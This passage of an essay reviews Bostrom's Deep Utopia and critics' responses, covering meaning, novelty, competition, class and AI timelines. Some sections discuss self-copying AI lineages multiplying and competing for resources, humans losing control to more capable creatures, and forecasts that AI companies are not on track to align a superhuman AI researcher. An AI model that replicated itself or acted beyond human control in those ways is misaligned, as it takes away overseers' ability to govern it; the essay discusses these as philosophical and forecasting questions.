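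Two things weaken his argument when it is applied to Bostrom's utopia. Many people today would refuse the tank because others depend on them, but nobody would depend on them in utopia. People also find it hard to judge a life so different from their own. Bostrom says people's goals come from their present circumstances, so imagining a very different condition can feel like contemplating "somebody else's life".

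The charge of cheating also fits some pleasures better than others. Nobody cheats by enjoying a hot bath, and a person who turned up her mood would hold no false beliefs as a result. Pride, however, has to be about something. A man who engineered in himself the pride of having written a novel, without writing one, would either be mistaken about himself or have a feeling that made no sense. The same goes for the sense of having understood a deep truth. Bostrom's defence therefore works well for plain pleasure but poorly for Alexander's walker, who has Einstein's excitement without having discovered anything.

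### Whether new experience runs out

People who wanted real reasons to be excited would need things to discover. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor reports that Bostrom spends many pages on whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. Those pages mainly convinced the blogger of their own confusion.

Superintelligent machines could make new art faster than anyone could get through it, but over a billion years a person might exhaust the possible kinds of art, so that each new work would be a slight variation on an old one. According to Alexander, Bostrom suggests that people could then adjust their standards of what is interesting and learn to notice finer differences. Autopotency would make this easier. Bostrom writes that someone with enough aesthetic sensitivity could be absorbed by a duck's beak for weeks, and he compares people who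 lack that sensitivity to patrol dogs at the Louvre. This differs from Peer's enjoyment of his chair legs, because the beak has detail that a better observer could find, whereas Peer doesn't need to find anything new in the legs to enjoy them.

Bostrom compares the pleasure of a cup of tea, which can be renewed endlessly, with the interest of Shakespeare, which a given reader might exhaust for good after a few decades of study. The pleasure of tea depends on little besides the tea and the drinker's thirst. The interest of *Hamlet* also depends on what the reader has already understood, so each reading leaves less for the next. An autopotent reader could erase her memory of *Hamlet* and come to it fresh, but she would be repeating earlier discoveries, not adding new ones to her life as a whole.

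If interest depends on how much an experience adds to what a person has already experienced, it starts to fall very early. With the same amount of new experience each year, the second year of life doubles the total, the fortieth adds about 2.6%, and the thousandth adds 0.1%. Most of the fall happens within an ordinary lifetime, yet few people conclude that life at forty is hardly worth living. Bostrom jokes to his students that his lectures will probably not interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. He suggests that in return they have gained the ability to think at a far more sophisticated level. He thinks adults who miss their childhood may miss being looked after and shielded from harsh realities, rather than learning faster.

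Even people who could develop no further could still have varied lives. Bostrom compares their lives to a "living kaleidoscope", in which fixed rules keep producing new patterns. Novelty alone would not be enough, though, because the patterns have to differ in ways that matter to somebody. Someone who thoroughly shuffled a pack of 52 cards once a second for a billion years would almost certainly never see the same order twice, since there are about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible orders, but would still find it dull.

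Whether they do depends on the scale. *New Book Summary* explains that any one person's ability to add something interesting seems extremely small at the largest scale, but that this doesn't matter at smaller ones. A funny story can make an evening for six friends even if it adds nothing to the history of a galaxy. The scale of time matters too, since a century of pleasant days may look uniform as a whole even though no two were alike. People already live with this, as almost nobody does anything new in a world of eight billion. Peer's life is unusual because it is monotonous even at a small scale, with one day's carving much like the next.

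### What nobody can control

Even the most capable civilisation would have finite matter and energy. What people value would also impose limits, since positional goods would stay scarce and only a despot could control what other people do. Schwitzgebel says in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* that Bostrom discusses these last two limits but underplays them.

Autopotency lets people get around some of these limits in ways that wealth alone does not. The owner of the second-largest yacht could delete his envy of the person who owns the largest. But a woman who wants a particular man to love her can only make herself feel that he does, or stop wanting it. Her actual wish depends on his feelings, and in a good society she may not edit his mind. Autopotency also can't change the past, so someone who never wrote a novel can't make it true that they did.

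### Schwitzgebel's evolutionary argument

Schwitzgebel thinks these limits are enough to keep the world far from solved or plastic in many circumstances. His warning that one fast-multiplying lineage could end everyone's plenty rests on these steps:

1. Evolution needs only different rates of reproduction and heritable traits that affect those rates.
2. Most highly advanced societies would probably meet both conditions. The first advanced AI that can copy itself and bind its descendants to a stable design will start a lineage.
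3. If its descendants multiply faster than they die, their number grows exponentially. Once there are several lineages, or one of them branches, they compete.
4. Resources are finite, even for a civilisation that uses 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light. Those who stay near the crowded centre will notice the limit most.
5. Beings with no interest in reproducing need resources too, so they cannot stay out of the competition.

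In such a world, someone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy would find "ten thousand other superintelligences with different plans" for it. Schwitzgebel concludes that purpose would not be scarce, because there would be plenty of difficult and important things to strive for. He raises a similar objection to the philosopher Susan Schneider, who has suggested that superintelligent AI might not be conscious because everything would come easily to it. He argues that some things would still be difficult for superintelligences if they had to compete with one another.

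Bostrom could reply that competition does not make human effort useful, just as wanting a bigger yacht does not make anyone employable once AI works better and more cheaply. If superintelligences are competing for the mountain, an ordinary human cannot compete with them and can only lose land to the winner. Schwitzgebel's world would then have scarcity but give ordinary humans no purpose. In a plastic world, however, humans could turn themselves into superintelligences and join the competition. Their efforts would matter again, but they would be under pressure to choose the minds that win, which may not be the minds they most want.

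A second reply concerns the third premise. Bostrom's term "singleton" means a world with a single point of decision at the highest level, which might be a world government, an AI or a self-enforcing moral code. A singleton could limit reproduction before competition began. Schwitzgebel doubts that such a peace would last, but his second premise also helps Bostrom. If an AI can bind its descendants to a stable design, a singleton's AI could bind its own to a limit on their numbers and send them to enforce that limit wherever others settle.

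Bostrom thinks advanced AI may make a singleton more likely, but "by no means a given", and he does not assume it would be good. If a malevolent ruler took control of it, people would have nowhere to flee and no outsiders to overthrow it. Even a well-meaning singleton might settle into one orthodoxy, because people would have no other society to compare it with. Bostrom can also reply that his book assumes good government from the start, so showing that utopia would not last doesn't settle what would be valuable in it if it did. That is a fair answer, but it makes the assumption much stronger, because the government would have to be good enough to stop every lineage that might outgrow the rest, for as long as the utopia lasted.

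## How reviewers judged the book and its premises

Reviewers questioned *Deep Utopia*'s assumption of good government, among others. Many, including some who enjoyed the book, also complained about how Bostrom wrote it.

### The form of the book

Kirkus Reviews, an American magazine, gave the book a starred review and called Bostrom "a marvelously energetic prose stylist" who could make even utilitarianism thrilling, but its reviewer tired of the three friends' dialogue after three pages. The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) called the experiment "admirably unique, bonkers and daring" but a failure, because Bostrom had put four or five books into one and the parts don't fit together. Hammerton mostly enjoyed the playfulness, though he expected detractors to say that a third of the length would have been enough, and he judged the approach "worthwhile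 but not wholly successful".

Two long stories interrupt the lectures. In one, a fox and a pig try and fail to improve life in their forest. Alexander saw only the vaguest connection between this story and the rest of the book. In the other, a rich man leaves his fortune to his space heater. The trustees have to benefit something that has no preferences, so they attach an AI to it, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. At the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater had asked, early on, to be disconnected and stay a heater. That is close to the problem of a plastic utopia, where each change also alters the person who will judge the next one.

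Alexander defends the lectures and stories as a welcome distraction in a 468-page work of philosophy, but he calls the lack of a story set in utopia "an important failure". Much of the book is about whether utopian lives could satisfy people as stories do, and writing such a story would have tested this. After finishing the book, he was not sure he could write one. He could imagine sports, communities and rituals, but not how a world without limits would fit together. Chace also wanted more description, and points out that Bostrom had shown he could provide it in his 2008 "Letter from Utopia".

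According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom acknowledges that a world like this would break every convention of storytelling. Stories need trouble, so the difficulty of setting one there may only mean that good lives make dull fiction. A novelist would also struggle to write about ten contented years of a real marriage. But Alexander asks whether outsiders could recognise these lives as meaningful, and Bostrom can't dismiss that test altogether, because he relies on an outsider's judgement himself when he calls Peer's life of carving chair legs boring.

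### The missing verdict

The fictional dean cuts off the last lecture before Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life, and his students remark that the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery". Chace calls this a "huge swerve" but grants that Bostrom gives fair warning by comparing the question to asking someone to recommend a shoe size. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a reviewer who complained that Bostrom surveys all the possible answers and avoids the harder task of making specific predictions. The Spectator quotes Bostrom describing his views as "complicated and uncertain and pluralistic-leaning".

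Hammerton's more precise objection is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh lost meaning against gained pleasure. In a made-up example, a life today scores 5 for pleasure and 5 for meaning, while a life in utopia scores 50 and 0. Adding the scores favors utopia, 50 to 10, but multiplying them, because neither pleasure nor meaning is worth much without the other, favors today's life, 25 to 0. A reader could accept everything Bostrom says about pleasure and meaning and still reach either result.

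Bostrom's main reply is that the book has a different purpose. In its opening pages he compares the subject to a "philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions let people study the basic components of their values. For example, he imagines parenting without its practical tasks, which leaves the bond between parent and child. That bond is hard to see in ordinary life because it is always mixed with feeding, teaching and protecting the child.

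This kind of experiment can succeed without reaching a verdict on utopia. However, it can only identify the values, whereas Hammerton wants to know how much each is worth. It is also less reliable than a real accelerator, because its only detector is the reader's sense of what matters, which developed in a world full of practical needs. Hammerton likes the comparison but regrets that Bostrom never returns to it.

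Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the book also has "a secret purpose". Some group, perhaps in an AI laboratory or a government, may one day have to decide what people want from the future, and he would like its members to have something to read first. He thinks their answer could depend on their attitude, so he wants to encourage a generous, open-minded and playful one. That explains the jokes and why he would not want to give readers a ready-made conclusion. But a group choosing between possible futures would need the weights that Hammerton asked for.

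Bostrom is not neutral either. In the same interview, he said he was "ultimately optimistic" that people could have a wonderful existence in a post-instrumental world, though they might have to give up some of their values. Kirkus Reviews thinks he may be a bit too optimistic in supposing that a society with the greatest possible technological capability would also be "very good". Chace, by contrast, complains that the book contains too little about the benefits of AI, even though Bostrom wrote it partly to relieve the gloom about AI.

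### Whose values, and who is in control

Hanson found it hard to care about Bostrom's central question. If the future contains creatures far more capable than people, he would rather know what they will do than what someone like himself might do among them. He also thinks it quite unlikely that people would stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world for long. Schwitzgebel's competing lineages are one way they could lose that control. A reader who commented on Hanson's post argued that creatures either contribute to an ecosystem or count as parasites, and asked what humans would contribute. Bostrom doesn't answer this in the book, because he assumes human control in order to ask what people would do with it.

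Hanson doubts that people would share Bostrom's values even if they kept control. He says the book is about people like its author, "leftist academics in rich Western societies", and has little to offer those who care about honour, conquest or having as many descendants as there are stars. He says some people in the Soviet Union hoped to find aliens because they thought such clever beings were sure to be communists. He finds it just as odd to expect values less than a century old to seem central to beings a billion years more advanced.

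This is partly unfair, since Bostrom's "quiet" values include honouring ancestors and keeping up traditions, which matter to many people outside Western universities. But no utopia open to everyone could fully satisfy people who want conquest or unlimited descendants, because one person's victory is another's defeat and enormous families would bring back Malthus's problem. Alexander suggests that a would-be conqueror might be satisfied by a century in a simulation as Napoleon, with little or no memory of any earlier life. This would be enough only for someone who wants the experience of conquest, and if the simulated soldiers were conscious, they would suffer real defeats.

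Hanson's point about change over time is harder to answer. Bostrom admitted to Clearer Thinking that when people form an opinion about, say, AI friends, it is very hard for them to get beyond their own upbringing and personality. If values change as much as Hanson expects, any detailed picture of a good life will be out of date long before anyone can live it. This is less of a problem for the particle accelerator, which is a way to examine the values people have now.

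### Beings other than humans

Ginevra Davis, who reviewed the book for Arena Magazine, finds it odd that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare at technological maturity. She calls it "a fantasy" that humans would rule a solved universe while keeping the bodies and desires they evolved on the African savanna. She thinks people who lived to see such a world would want to change, and she expects most of its inhabitants to be new kinds of being, some of them not biological. Since Bostrom helped to found a transhumanist organisation and knows this well, she wonders what world he is really writing about.

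Cuthbertson reports that Bostrom means his utopia for any conscious being, including AI. Bostrom also told Clearer Thinking that he hopes the future will go well for animals and digital minds, and that people presumably shouldn't insist on humans surviving "in exactly their current forms". Davis's objection is still a good one, because saying that other minds should benefit doesn't establish what would be good for them. In most of Bostrom's cases, such as golf, parenting and weddings, he starts from a human life and takes away the practical reasons for what people do. A mind that had never needed to earn a living or look after a body might not miss those reasons. The space heater comes closest to a case about such a mind, and the trustees' difficulty is that they don't know what would benefit it.

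### Whether problems would ever run out

Chace finds a solved world implausible, since every challenge people have met so far has revealed several new ones. Chace prefers "protopia", the writer Kevin Kelly's term for a condition in which everything is very good and gets a little better each day.

A story from Clearer Thinking suggests that the two ideas are closer than they look. Spencer Greenberg, the interviewer, had heard of a tribe that believed in an afterlife like ordinary life, except that the cows gave more milk, though he wasn't sure the story was true. Bostrom replied that people in that afterlife would dream of another with sweeter fruit and softer beds. If they repeated this often enough, they would reach a solved world. A protopia that improves every day would therefore reach one too, unless the improvements kept shrinking or new problems appeared as fast as people solved the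 old ones.

Even an endless supply of problems would not restore human purpose if machines were better at solving them. Chace's protopia could be post-instrumental, with AI making each day's improvement while people watched. But Chace and Bostrom agree that direction matters. Bostrom advises looking for the best trajectory rather than the best final state, which would suit a protopian well.

The Economist warns that people might run out of wants. They could challenge themselves by settling a new planet and rebuilding civilisation from scratch, but eventually even that might not seem worth the trouble. Economists usually assume that wants are unlimited, and an AI utopia would test that assumption. Older fears of this kind look mistaken so far. Bostrom cites John Stuart Mill's fear that there might not be enough music to keep everyone happy, and The Spectator replies that people now have more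 recordings than they can cope with. But this evidence covers less than two centuries, and plenty of music doesn't guarantee that anyone will still want to listen after a thousand years.

### Class and ownership

Smith complains that Bostrom mostly neglects class, asking "utopia for who?" Bostrom does write that advanced automation makes capital "a substitute for labor". Smith asks who will own that capital, and doubts that Silicon Valley's elites would share their income with the people of Pakistan or Chad. In a plastic utopia the rich could also buy better bodies and minds. Smith quotes Harari's prediction that the gap between those who can engineer bodies and brains and those who can't will be wider than the gap between modern humans and Neanderthals.

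Bostrom again answers that he assumes good governance, under which everybody gets a share. He counts oppression among the problems of governance that he set aside, so he didn't overlook it. But ownership also affects whether a society is post-instrumental in the first place. If a few owners could stop everyone else's income whenever they liked, the others would have a practical reason to please them. If the owners wanted flattery from humans, machines couldn't supply it on the others' behalf, so human effort would still be necessary however good the machines were.

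Smith also fears what believers might do to bring utopia about. Someone who is certain that paradise lies ahead can justify anything to reach it, as a suicide bomber does. Bostrom's refusal to promote utopia and his interest in the path as well as the destination give some protection against this. Cave (2026) instead draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century in *Principles for a New Utopianism* to propose a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope, in which people decide which changes they want from AI.

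### Whether the question is too remote

In November 2024 Hammerton expected many readers to see the problem of deep redundancy as a low priority. Cuthbertson had written in the spring that technological maturity could be "years or millennia away". But Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that AI timelines looked fairly short, and that a solved world might follow not long after advanced machine intelligence arrived.

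Two years later, some forecasters expect the first part of this very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November.

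Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He doubts that AI systems can keep improving their successors very rapidly without more computing power. His median date for full automation is 2040, still only sixteen years after Hammerton's review.

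These forecasts are about AI replacing human workers, especially experts, so they are most relevant to the post-work utopia. But even if AI could do all white-collar work, people would still do much of the nursing and plumbing until robots could do it. A post-instrumental utopia would also need machines that could raise children, and a plastic utopia would need safe ways to alter the brain. Superintelligent AI might develop these technologies quickly, but the forecasts do not give dates for them.

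They also don't predict that things will go well. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and call for a pause or a much slower pace. Readers who in 2024 thought utopia was too distant to worry about might now think that preventing a disaster matters more. Bostrom agrees that people should spend most of their time on prevention, but he thinks somebody should probably ask at some point what comes afterwards.

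### How reviewers used the five kinds

Only Smith lists all five utopias. Cuthbertson leaves out the governance and cultural one, and Hammerton names the post-scarcity, post-work and post-instrumental ones. Arena Magazine and The Economist mention two each, while Alexander, Chace, Hanson, Kirkus Reviews and The Spectator name none. Alexander and Chace each use a simpler contrast, between shallow and deep utopias or shallow and deep redundancy. This reflects the book's emphasis, since Hammerton says that most of it is about deep redundancy.

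The simpler contrast makes it easy to confuse plenty with the end of work. The Economist complains that "post-scarcity" is a misleading label because land would still be scarce. That complaint would not apply to "post-work", Smith's label for the same world.
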